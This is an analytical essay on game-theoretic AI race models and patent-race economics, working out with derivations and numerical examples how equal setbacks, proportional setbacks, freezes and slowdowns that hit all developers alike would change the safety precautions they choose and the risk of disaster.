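# What formal AI race models predict about a delay that hits every competitor equally

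## Race models and the different kinds of equal delay

Race models are mathematical descriptions of a competition to build a new technology first. Economists have written them since the late 1970s, at first about patents and industrial research. In the versions about artificial intelligence, a developer can often finish sooner by spending less on safety, but this risks a disaster that, in most of these models, ruins every competitor, including the careful ones. Most of this research is about how competition affects that risk. Few papers directly address what happens when an outside event, such as a shortage of chips, delays all the competitors equally. The competitors might use the delay to be more careful, or they might run the same race some months later. Many of the answers follow from the papers' equations but are not stated in the papers.

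### The calls to slow down in 2026

Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported in January 2026 that shortages of critical components, including high-bandwidth memory, were limiting how quickly AI could grow. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thought that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". A severe enough shortage would in effect pause AI development without anyone deciding to.

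At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both favoured slower progress if their rivals slowed too, but they were responding to different proposals. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause that every company and country joined. Amodei said "I would prefer that" on a different panel, in reply to Hassabis's wish for a "slightly slower pace". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the two remarks together as answers about a pause, which makes Amodei sound more willing to stop than he was.

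The obstacle for both men was enforcement. In the World Economic Forum transcript, the moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that a deal binding both sides to go slower would be very hard to enforce. His own remedy was for the United States to stop selling chips to China, which would delay only one side.

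In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Pacing means letting capability advance only as fast as safety does. Fortune (2026) noted that the statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up, but stressing that pacing does not mean halting model training. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to slow down. At the end of that month, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised safety controls and audits,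 but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord sets no limit on speed. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wanted legal speed limits but still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

A chip shortage would limit training even if companies were willing to break an agreement to slow down, so it avoids the enforcement problem that the executives described. However, it does not determine how the companies would behave during the shortage. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause proposals on the grounds that nobody could say what to do with the extra time, and the same objection applies to an unplanned delay.

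### What a race model contains

The competitors in a race model, called teams here, may be companies or states. The best-known race model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability, meaning its ability to build the AI before accounting for the slowdown from safety precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets capability as how quickly a firm could develop the AI without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk of disaster). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI and takes the prize. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it does not, the disaster wipes out every team's payoff,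 regardless of the losers' safety levels.

Other models keep the same basic structure but change who bears the risk or what the competitors choose. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a race consists of a number of development steps. Safe participants give up some payoff and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones give up nothing and move faster. An unsafe participant risks a setback, but that setback does not affect the others. Gan fixes each lab's safety effort and lets the lab choose how much of its computing power goes to capability research, so the dangerous choice is how fast to go. Fudenberg and Koh also make speed the choice in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). Each of their two firms sets a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and danger begins once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold that rises at its own steady rate.

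In some models, therefore, asking whether a delay makes teams "more careful" means asking whether they take more precautions, and in others it means asking whether they choose to go slower.

### Equilibrium, hazard and discounting

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams are about equally capable, neither knows exactly who is ahead, and both start with full precautions. Each has an even chance of winning, and there is no risk of disaster. One team then sees that cutting its precautions slightly would noticeably improve its odds of winning and add only a slight risk of disaster, so it makes the cut. The other team does the same for the same reason. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium this way, with each reducing its safety little by little in response to the others.

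The teams can stop cutting safety before it reaches zero, because each round of cuts makes the winner more likely to cause a disaster, which makes winning worth less. At some point the gain from slightly better odds of winning no longer exceeds the loss from the added risk, and neither team wants to raise or lower its safety level alone. Both are then worse off than when they started, because their chances of winning are still even but there is now a risk of disaster.

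A delay can change a team's choices only if it changes how much cutting safety improves the team's odds of winning, how much winning is worth to the team, or how much risk the cut adds.

Models that run over time also need the concept of a hazard, the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. The total is less than 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed safely. Gan also separates state hazard, the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard builds up with time, while step hazard builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

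Discounting means valuing a later payoff less than an earlier one. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a prize that arrives a year late loses about 3 percent of its value, which gives a team a mild reason to hurry even without rivals. Hazard also reduces the value of future profits. In the payoff formula of *Racing to Ruin*, accumulated hazard appears in the same exponent as the discount rate, so a constant 1 percent monthly risk of losing everything reduces the value of future profits exactly as much as an extra percentage point of monthly discounting would.

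### Five ways to delay everyone

"The same delay for everyone" can mean several things, and the differences matter to the result.

An equal setback subtracts the same amount from every team's capability. A proportional setback multiplies every team's capability by the same factor below one, so the strongest team loses the most. A freeze stops every team's progress for a fixed time, after which it resumes at its old speed. A slowdown makes a lasting cut to every team's maximum speed, by the same factor for each. Finally, the price of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to develop and run AI) may rise for everyone.

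An invented example shows how the first four differ. Suppose building the AI takes 100 points of capability. Team A has 60 points, Team B has 50, and each gains 2 points a month at full speed.

| Kind of delay | Starting points, A and B | A arrives after | B arrives after | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 and 50 | 20 months | 25 months | 5 months |
| Equal setback of 10 points | 50 and 40 | 25 months | 30 months | 5 months |
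| Proportional setback to 80 percent | 48 and 40 | 26 months | 30 months | 4 months |
| Freeze of 5 months | 60 and 50 | 25 months | 30 months | 5 months |
| Slowdown to 80 percent of full speed | 60 and 50 | 25 months | 31.25 months | 6.25 months |

Each of the four delays postpones A's arrival by five or six months, but the proportional setback shortens A's lead and the slowdown lengthens it. In Gan's model, each extra month of lead multiplies a team's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Gan doesn't apply this formula to the dates in the table, but doing so gives A a 59 percent chance of the prize with no delay, and the same chance after the equal setback or the freeze. The chance is 57 percent after the proportional setback and 62 percent after the slowdown.

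The equal setback and the freeze give identical dates only because progress in the example is steady. If research speeds up as capability grows, as it does in Gan's model, losing 10 points delays B by more months than it delays A, because B has to regain them at a lower level of capability, where research is slower. A freeze still delays both teams by five months.

A freeze also differs from a pause that a team chooses for itself. Gan assumes that a lab's computing power keeps growing during such a pause, so the lab resumes with more compute than it had when it stopped. A chip shortage could stop that growth.

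The table omits price rises because their effect depends on what the teams give up. If the price of compute rises by 25 percent and budgets stay the same, each team can buy 80 percent as much. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, a team that cut all its uses of compute by the same proportion would keep about 89 percent of its research speed, and A would arrive after roughly 22 months. But if A had enough compute in safety work, it could take the whole cut from there and arrive on the original date with a more dangerous system.

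### Three separate questions and the neutral delay

Discussions of slowing AI often run three questions together. One is whether a delay changes the safety that teams choose. Another is whether it changes the probability of disaster. The last is whether it does neither and only moves the arrival date. A neutral delay is one that leaves every team's equilibrium safety and speed choices unchanged. (Under a slowdown, a team that still develops as fast as it can has not changed its speed choice, even though its progress is slower.)

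A neutral delay can still change the probability of disaster. Suppose the five-month freeze leaves both teams' choices as they were. If all the danger is step hazard and nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, the teams take the same steps with the same risks, only later. If the systems already in use carry a state hazard of 1 percent a month, the freeze adds five months of exposure and about a 5 percent chance of disaster. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes this kind of risk, because capabilities already above the safety threshold go on generating danger during a pause until the threshold catches up. Safety research during the freeze reduces the risk. In Gan's calibration, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. With enough research, the freeze would lower the total risk even though no team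 had become more cautious.

When a delay changes the teams' choices, the arrival date moves by more or less than the delay. It moves by more if teams respond with extra precautions, and by less if they respond by cutting precautions.

A delay can still cause losses when it leaves the risk unchanged. At Gan's discount rate, a five-month delay reduces the value of the prize to the winning team by a little over 1 percent. People outside the race may lose much more. Amodei, for example, writes that his father died of a disease that was cured just a few years later.

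Whether a delay is neutral depends partly on how the model turns head starts into chances of winning. In Gan's contest, the odds depend only on the differences between arrival dates, so moving every date by a month doesn't change them. Gan notes that, within a standard family of contest formulas, only one has this property. If the odds depended instead on the ratio of the two arrival dates, the five-month freeze would shrink A's advantage even though its lead would still be five months, because B would take 1.2 times as long as A rather than 1.25 times. *Racing to the Precipice* scores each team by capability minus safety. This ranking also depends on differences, and an equal setback leaves every difference in capability unchanged.

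## The racing-to-the-precipice model and an equal setback

An equal setback does not change the teams' ranking, but it could still change their safety levels if another part of the model depended on the teams' absolute capability. Checking this requires the full model, which Armstrong and colleagues issued as a technical report in 2013 and published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016.

### The full model

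Each of the n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and the capability range, μ (mu). Every value in that interval is equally likely, and each team's capability is independent of the others'. A team with safety level s has a score of c − s, and if it wins, its AI works with probability s.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins safely. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

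Capability and safety share a unit because a team's score is its capability minus its safety. One unit of capability is the progress a team gives up by going from no precautions to full precautions. This is why *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If μ is 10, differences in skill usually far exceed what a team could gain by dropping its precautions, whereas if μ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking slightly fewer precautions.

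The equilibrium depends on whether the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Armstrong and colleagues thought the first case was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was to build or which research would lead to it.

### Safety when teams know nothing

With no information, a team has no reason to choose differently from its rivals, so all n teams choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, it turns a loss into a win if the best rival was ahead by less than ε, which has probability ε/μ. This probability doesn't depend on the number of teams. With more rivals, a team is less likely to be near the front, but a team near the front is more likely to have a rival just ahead of it. These two effects cancel when capabilities are evenly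 spread.

Winning is worth s to the team, and letting a rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win adds es. The gain from the cut is therefore (ε/μ) × es. The cost is ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be more likely to fail by ε. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 2, safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60 percent. At that level, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. This adds 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002 to the team's expected payoff, and the added risk subtracts the same amount, 0.01/5 = 0.002.

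### Safety when teams know only their own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, can base its safety level on it, and any team with capability x chooses the same level, s(x). Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score, since otherwise it would do better to destroy some of its own capability. The most capable team therefore wins. A team with capability x beats any one rival with probability x/μ, and all n − 1 rivals with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

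Cutting safety by ε takes the team past rivals who are slightly more capable than it is. How much more capable depends on how fast safety rises with capability. If safety rises by 0.2 for each unit of capability, scores rise by only 0.8 per unit, and a cut of ε is enough to pass rivals who are up to ε/0.8 more capable. In general the cut reaches ε/(1 − s′) up the range, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The team's chance of winning increases by

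ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′)μⁿ⁻¹].

As before, each extra win is worth es, and the cost is ε times the chance of winning anyway, which is now (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. When the two sides are set equal, μ drops out and the condition becomes

es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′).

A straight line through zero satisfies it. Writing s = kx, so that s′ = k, gives ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, and therefore

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

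With five teams and an enmity of 1, each team sets its safety level at a fifth of its capability, so a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.3.

When enmity is 1, the teams face the same problem as bidders in a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays its own bid. Capability corresponds to the item's value to a bidder, the score to the bid, and safety to the margin the winner keeps. When n bidders have valuations spread evenly upwards from zero, each leaves a margin of 1/n of its valuation, just as a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/n. A strong team can be careful for the same reason that a bidder with a high valuation can bid well below it.

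### Safety when everyone knows everything

When all capabilities are public, the top team wins, and its safety depends on Δ (delta), the capability gap between it and the second team.

Suppose the top team chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the second team has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, which means choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win and receive about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it receives (1 − e)s. Undercutting pays only if

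s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or in other words s > Δ/e.

The top team can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, without giving the second team a reason to undercut. With a gap of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, this limit is 0.5. If the top team chose 0.8, the second team could win with safety just under 0.55, for a payoff of just under 0.55 instead of the 0.4 it gets by staying behind. If the top team chose 0.6, undercutting would still pay just under 0.35, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. At 0.5, the second team gets no more than 0.25 either way, so it has no reason to undercut. Any lower-ranked team would have to sacrifice even more safety to win, so it stays behind too.

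The second team's safety level is what stops the top team from being more careful, but Armstrong and colleagues do not give it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) do, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They study two states in a version of the model where a higher score improves the odds of winning but luck also plays a part. As the role of luck approaches zero, the top team's safety approaches Δ/e and the second team's approaches (1 − e) times that. In the example, the second team chooses a safety level of 0.25, which brings its score level with the top team's, so the top team would lose if it added any more precautions.

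Without luck, and if the more capable team wins ties, the model also has less safe equilibria, such as safety levels of 0.4 for the top team and 0.15 for the second. Adding luck settles which equilibrium to use. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when luck plays any part, there is only one equilibrium in which neither team randomises, and it approaches Δ/e as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

### Subtracting the same amount from everyone

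Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss delays, but the effect of an equal setback follows from their model's equations.

An equal setback of any size is a neutral delay in this model. It lowers every team's capability, and therefore every team's score, by the same amount, d, so the differences between scores don't change. For any safety levels the teams might choose, the same team wins, the risk of disaster is the same, and every team's payoff is the same. Each team therefore gains or loses as much as before by changing its safety level, so the equilibria are also the same.

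This follows directly from two of the formulas. With public information, safety depends on Δ, and subtracting d from the capabilities of both top teams does not change Δ. With no information, safety depends on μ, the width of the range of capabilities. If that range runs from 0 to 2, a setback of 0.5 shifts it to between −0.5 and 1.5, but its width is still 2. Negative capabilities are not a problem because only the order of the scores matters.

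In the private-information formula, x is a team's height above the bottom of the capability range. It is easy to misread as absolute capability because the formula contains x and not μ, and because the two are equal when the range starts at zero. The derivation assumes that starting point when it uses x/μ as the chance of beating one rival. Take the team at 1.5 among five teams with an enmity of 1. A setback of 0.5 lowers its capability to 1.0, but it also lowers the bottom of the range by 0.5. The team is still 1.5 above the bottom, still has a 75 percent chance of beating any one rival, and still chooses a safety level of 0.3. Putting 1.0 into the formula would give 0.2 and wrongly imply that an equal delay makes every team more reckless.

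The lower figure would apply to a team that had lost 0.5 while its rivals lost nothing, or to one that wrongly believed it was the only team delayed. An equal setback is therefore neutral only if teams know that the others have lost the same amount.

Emery-Xu and colleagues write the private-information solution in a form that avoids the trap. For two states it is

s(x) = ∫F(c)ᵉdc / F(x)ᵉ, up to a maximum of 1,

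where F(c) is the probability that a rival's capability, adjusted for luck, is below c, and the integral runs over all values up to x. If every capability falls by d, the whole curve F slides down with the team and the answer does not change. With evenly spread capabilities and no luck, the formula reduces to x/(e + 1), which is what Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives for two teams. Since nothing in the sliding argument depends on the shape of F, an equal setback is neutral for uneven spreads of capability as well.

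Adding luck does not change the result either. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the odds of one state against another depend only on the difference between their scores, and an equal setback cancels out of that difference. The same holds in the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the sliding scale of safety with two options. A state can pause, at a safety level of 1, or race at a safety level of 0.85, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe can be much worse than losing to a rival in this model, so pausing can be in a state's own interest. The capability gap still determines each state's chance of winning, so an equal setback does not change whether two states race or pause.

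### Multiplying everyone's capability by the same factor

A proportional setback has a different effect because it shrinks the capability range. Halving every capability also halves μ, Δ and every team's height above the bottom of the range. Safety also falls by half wherever it was below its maximum of 1.

In the no-information example, halving μ from 2 to 1 reduces safety from 0.4 to 0.2. The teams are now closer in capability, so cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point instead of half a point. At the old safety level of 0.4, the cut gains a team 0.004 and still loses it only 0.002. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2, where the prize is worth so much less that the gain again equals the loss.

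The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the total probability of disaster to the same five teams with an enmity of 1.

| What teams know | Before any delay (μ = 2) | After an equal setback | After capabilities halve (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 67% | 83% |

A proportional setback does not reduce safety among uninformed teams if μ stays at or above en. If μ were 12, halving it to 6 would leave the five teams at full safety, because en is 5.

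Armstrong and colleagues proved that a larger μ means a lower risk of disaster in all three information cases. They thought people could do little about μ, since the technology largely determines it, and suggested directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. They did not consider that an outside event might change μ for everyone at once. A shortage that sets strong teams back more than weak ones would lower μ for everyone and so raise the risk of disaster.

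In Roussel and colleagues' model, a proportional setback also encourages racing. It narrows the gap between the two states, and the model predicts that the temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level.

### The model in months

It is hard to judge whether a real delay resembles an equal or a proportional setback when capability is an abstract number, so the model is easier to apply if capability is measured in time. Suppose each team has a date on which it would finish with no precautions, and full precautions would add a fixed number of months. One unit of capability then equals that number of months, and the capability gap is the top team's lead in months divided by the months that full precautions add.

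If the top team leads by 3 months, full safety takes 12 months, enmity is 0.5, and all capabilities are public, then the gap is 3/12 = 0.25 and the top team's safety is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Suppose that without precautions the top team would finish in month 24 and the second team in month 27. The top team spends 6 months on precautions and the second team spends 3, so both are ready in month 30, and the top team wins the tie.

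Now suppose a freeze stops everyone for 9 months. The model doesn't include time, so the freeze can affect it only by changing the teams' capabilities, the gap between them, or how much safety work slows a team. The freeze delays both finishing dates by 9 months, an equal setback of 9/12 = 0.75. The lead is still 3 months and full safety still takes 12 months, so the top team again chooses a safety level of 0.5. The AI arrives in month 39 with the same 50 percent risk of disaster.

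A slowdown can have a different result. If every team's speed halves, the finishing dates without precautions become months 48 and 54, and the lead doubles to 6 months. The effect on safety depends on whether the precautions slow down too.

| Situation | Lead | Time full safety takes | Capability gap | Top team's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 3 months | 12 months | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Freeze of 9 months | 3 months | 12 months | 0.25 | 0.5 |
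| Half speed, safety work unaffected | 6 months | 12 months | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half speed, safety work slowed equally | 6 months | 24 months | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Safety work takes twice as long, lead unchanged | 3 months | 24 months | 0.125 | 0.25 |

In both half-speed cases, the AI arrives in month 60, after the top team has spent 12 months on precautions. Those 12 months are enough for full safety in one case but only half of that in the other. The delay and the lead are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how much safety a team gets for each month it gives up.

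In this example, the equation s = Δ/e means that the time the top team can spend on precautions equals its lead divided by the enmity, until it reaches full safety. At an enmity of 1, that time equals its lead, because the second team would take no precautions. At 0.5, it is twice the lead, because the second team also has something to lose from a disaster and takes some precautions. A delay adds to the months available for safety only if it increases the lead or reduces the enmity.

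Some actual plans rely on this kind of exchange. In Plan C of *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), the leading AI company has a lead of 2 to 9 months and uses it to work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. If full safety took 12 months and enmity were 1, that lead would correspond to a safety level between about 0.17 and 0.75. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 6 months or more would be enough for full safety.

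Recent leads have mostly been near the bottom of Greenblatt's range or below it. According to The Decoder, the median model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, has stayed there for about seven weeks since early 2024. OpenAI's o1 lasted just over three months, the longest stay after GPT-4's year. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If full safety again takes 12 months and enmity is 0.5, a seven-week lead would give a safety level of about 0.27 and a four-month lead about 0.67.

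These figures illustrate the scale and are not estimates of risk. The index covers models that people outside the companies can test, but a company's lead in unreleased systems could be longer or shorter. The 12 months is an invented number, since nobody knows how long full safety would take, and the result is as sensitive to that number as it is to the lead.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, a freeze leaves safety unchanged whether it lasts nine months or nine years, partly because the model contains so little. Each team makes a single choice, and then the race ends. Fudenberg and Koh class the model as a static game for this reason, and they add in their July paper that questions about whether teams can observe one another and coordinate over time do not arise in it. The model also has no discount rate, no hazard that builds up while teams wait, and no safety research that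 could make precautions easier to take in the meantime.

Armstrong and colleagues list a dynamic process among the refinements they left out, and they suggest one in which teams might reach the equilibrium through many small cuts in precautions. If teams adjust this way, a freeze might not be neutral even in their model. A freeze that came before the teams had finished adjusting to one another would give them more time to cut precautions, so they would be closer to the dangerous equilibrium when development resumed. A team's leaders might also become more cautious during the freeze if they came to see the danger as real. The model does not allow for this, because in it the link between safety and risk is fixed and known to everyone from the start.

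The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption and replace it with a parameter for decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in score determines who wins. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety does little to improve a team's chance of winning, so teams are careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that if teams know only their own capability, or no one's, more decisiveness always increases risk, unless the risk is zero. An equal setback does not in itself change decisiveness. But if the route to the technology became clearer during a delay, decisiveness would rise and the delay would no longer be neutral.

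Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the remaining work would take. It increased funding drastically and later went ahead with the Trinity test despite Edward Teller's earlier fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

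Finally, the model assumes that risk depends only on the winner's safety. This fits poorly with technologies that teams test many times before anyone finishes, and Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by counting the loser's precautions as part of total safety. Each state then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and safety falls. For two uninformed states with an enmity of 1, giving both states' precautions equal weight halves equilibrium safety compared with counting only the winner's. An equal setback is still neutral in this version, since it changes neither the width of the capability range nor the share of the risk that each state controls.

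## Freezes, slower progress and longer races

Older models of patent races include time, which *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out. They contain no safety choice, but they show when a delay gives teams a reason to hurry.

### A constant chance of finishing

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, described a race in which each team pays for its research once, at the start. The outlay, x, buys a constant chance per year of finishing, h. The first team to finish takes the whole prize, P. If the rivals' combined chance per year is a, the team's expected profit is

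P × h/(a + h + r) − x,

where r is the discount rate. Without discounting, the fraction would simply be the team's share of the total chance of finishing. With two equal teams that each have a chance of 0.167 a year and a discount rate of 5 percent, it is 0.43 instead of 0.5, because the winner has to wait for the prize.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed how the teams pay. Each has a running cost of x per year until somebody wins, so its expected profit, leaving aside any fixed cost, is

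(P × h − x)/(a + h + r).

This small change reverses one of Loury's main results. An extra rival makes each team spend less in his model but more in theirs. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, considered running costs more realistic because real firms can stop spending once a rival has won the patent.

*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) gives a worked example with running costs. Two teams compete for a prize of about 0.23 at a discount rate of 5 percent. A team's effort equals its chance of finishing per year, and the yearly cost is half the square of the effort. In equilibrium, each team's effort is 0.167, the race lasts three years on average, and being in the race is worth 0.064 to each team. Effort equals the prize minus the value of being in the race, because a team that wins today gives up its place in a race it might have won later anyway. A team therefore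 works harder when that place is worth less.

In all these models, a team's chance of finishing next month depends only on what it is spending now, so a team that has worked for five years is no closer to the invention than one that started yesterday. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a contest isn't really a race, because no firm can pull ahead.

### Surprise freezes and expected freezes

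These papers do not report the effect of a freeze, but it follows from their equations. Suppose a one-year freeze takes Doraszelski's two teams by surprise. When it ends, the prize, the rival, the discount rate and the cost of effort are the same as before, and neither team has gained or lost ground. Both therefore return to an effort of 0.167, and the expected wait is then three years again. In Loury's version, the teams have already paid, so they have nothing left to change. A surprise freeze is therefore a neutral delay in both versions.

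If teams expect a freeze, they work harder before it starts. Just before a one-year freeze, a place in the race is worth about 5 percent less than usual, because any later win is delayed by a year, but winning before the freeze is worth as much as ever. Each team's effort therefore rises to about 0.170, or 2 percent above normal. It would rise by more than 8 percent before a five-year freeze and by 38 percent before a permanent ban. The extra effort builds up gradually, and two years before a one-year freeze it is about half as large as on the last day.

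The closest published case is Reinganum's model, in which every team abandons the project after a known date. She proved that effort rises as the date approaches, and that moving the date further away lowers effort at every point before it. Part of the rise occurs because her model discounts the costs of research but not the prize, an oddity that Doraszelski points out. Setting the discount rate to zero in her formula removes this oddity, but with two teams, effort at the deadline is still one and a half times what it is long before. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) derives the best deadline for a Loury-type race in which late inventions earn nothing.

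Teams resume work after a freeze, so they have less reason to hurry than teams facing a final deadline. But if AI developers could see a shortage coming, they might still rush to finish before it began, and in most AI race models rushing means taking fewer precautions. The added danger would come before the delay, and the teams would return to their usual effort afterwards.

These calculations assume that teams spend nothing during the freeze. If Doraszelski's teams had to keep paying their full running costs, a freeze of more than about four years would cost each of them more than its place in the race was worth. At least one would then do better to quit, and any team that stayed would face different competition after the freeze.

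The result that a surprise freeze is neutral also assumes that past work has no effect on the chance of success. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) drops this assumption. In its model, teams build up knowledge that raises their chance of finishing, but they can lose it over time as staff leave and organisations forget. If knowledge lasts forever, a surprise freeze is still neutral. If it fades continuously at 20 percent a year, both teams come back from a one-year freeze with about 82 percent of the knowledge they had, so the freeze resembles a proportional setback. They would probably work harder than before, since Doraszelski found that a team tends to cut its research spending as its own knowledge grows. A change in a rival's knowledge can push spending either way, but this effect was weaker in his simulations.

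### Measuring time in steps of progress

A slowdown lasts, so the teams do not return to the old race. There is a simple way to work out what kind of race they are in instead. Suppose every team's speed falls to a fraction k of what it was. Call the progress that a team used to make in one month at full speed a step, and measure time in steps. Each step now takes 1/k months. Counted in steps, the teams advance just as they did before, but everything that runs by the calendar has changed:

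- The discount rate per step is r/k. At half speed, Gan's 0.25 percent a month becomes 0.5 percent a step.
- A hazard that builds up with time is also divided by k. At half speed, a state hazard of 1 percent a month becomes about 2 percent a step.
- A fixed time lag covers k times as many steps. If it takes three months to discover that a rival has broken an agreement, the rival gains three steps in that time at full speed and one and a half at half speed.

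Slowing everyone down is therefore the same as running the old race with teams that are more impatient, face more danger per step from anything that builds up with time, and catch cheating after fewer steps. Step hazard does not change. (The safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises by more per step, which makes the slowed race safer.)

The hazard usually matters more than discounting. At half speed, twelve steps take two years instead of one. At Gan's discount rate, the prize then loses about 6 percent of its value instead of 3 percent, while a state hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a 21 percent chance of disaster instead of 11 percent. If teams cannot affect that hazard, it gives them a reason to hurry, as discounting does. If the hazard grows with capability, hurrying also brings the more dangerous systems sooner, so the hazard could lead teams to speed up or slow down.

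The rule also holds only if the prize arrives as a lump sum at the finish and running costs fall in proportion to speed, so that each step costs as much as before. If teams spend the same amount each month but make half the progress, each step costs twice as much, which can matter far more than the change in the discount rate.

### Impatient teams can spend more

More impatient teams spend less on research in Loury's race and more in Lee and Wilde's. In Loury's race, a team pays at the start and collects the prize later, so a higher discount rate lowers the value of the prize but not the cost. Both papers work out how a team responds to its rivals' chance of finishing, a. If the prize is a fixed lump sum, the discount rate, r, appears in the formulas only as part of the sum a + r, so a more impatient team behaves like one facing faster rivals. In Lee and Wilde's race, that means it spends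 more. In Doraszelski's equation, this happens because discounting lowers the value of staying in the race, which makes winning now worth more by comparison.

The table shows what happens to Doraszelski's two teams when every team's speed halves. In the first row, the same teams compete in Loury's race, where they pay the whole cost at the start.

| How teams pay | Effort before | Effort at half speed | Expected length of race |
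|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 0.239 | 0.237 | 2.1 years, then 4.2 |
| As they go, with costs falling along with speed | 0.167 | 0.175 | 3 years, then 5.7 |
| As they go, with costs unchanged | 0.167 | 0.093 | 3 years, then 10.8 |

Halving the speed doubles the discount rate per step, but effort changes by only 1 percent in the first case and rises by only 5 percent in the second. At Gan's discount rate of about 3 percent a year, the second figure would be about 4 percent. When each step costs twice as much, effort falls by 44 percent, and the slowdown delays the invention by far more than the loss of speed alone would.

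The effect of impatience also varies in other research. Reinganum found that a higher discount rate does not consistently raise or lower effort over the course of her race. *Innovation, Industry Equilibrium, and Discount Rates* (Bustamante and Zucchi, 2023) models an industry that new firms can enter. If nothing else changes, a higher discount rate makes a firm invest less in research. But it also keeps new firms out, and existing firms respond to the weaker threat by investing more. US data from 1982 to 2017 fit this pattern. When investors demanded more compensation for risk, there were fewer public companies, but they spent a larger share of their assets on research. This is a correlation, and a lasting cut in the speed of research might not affect entry in the same way.

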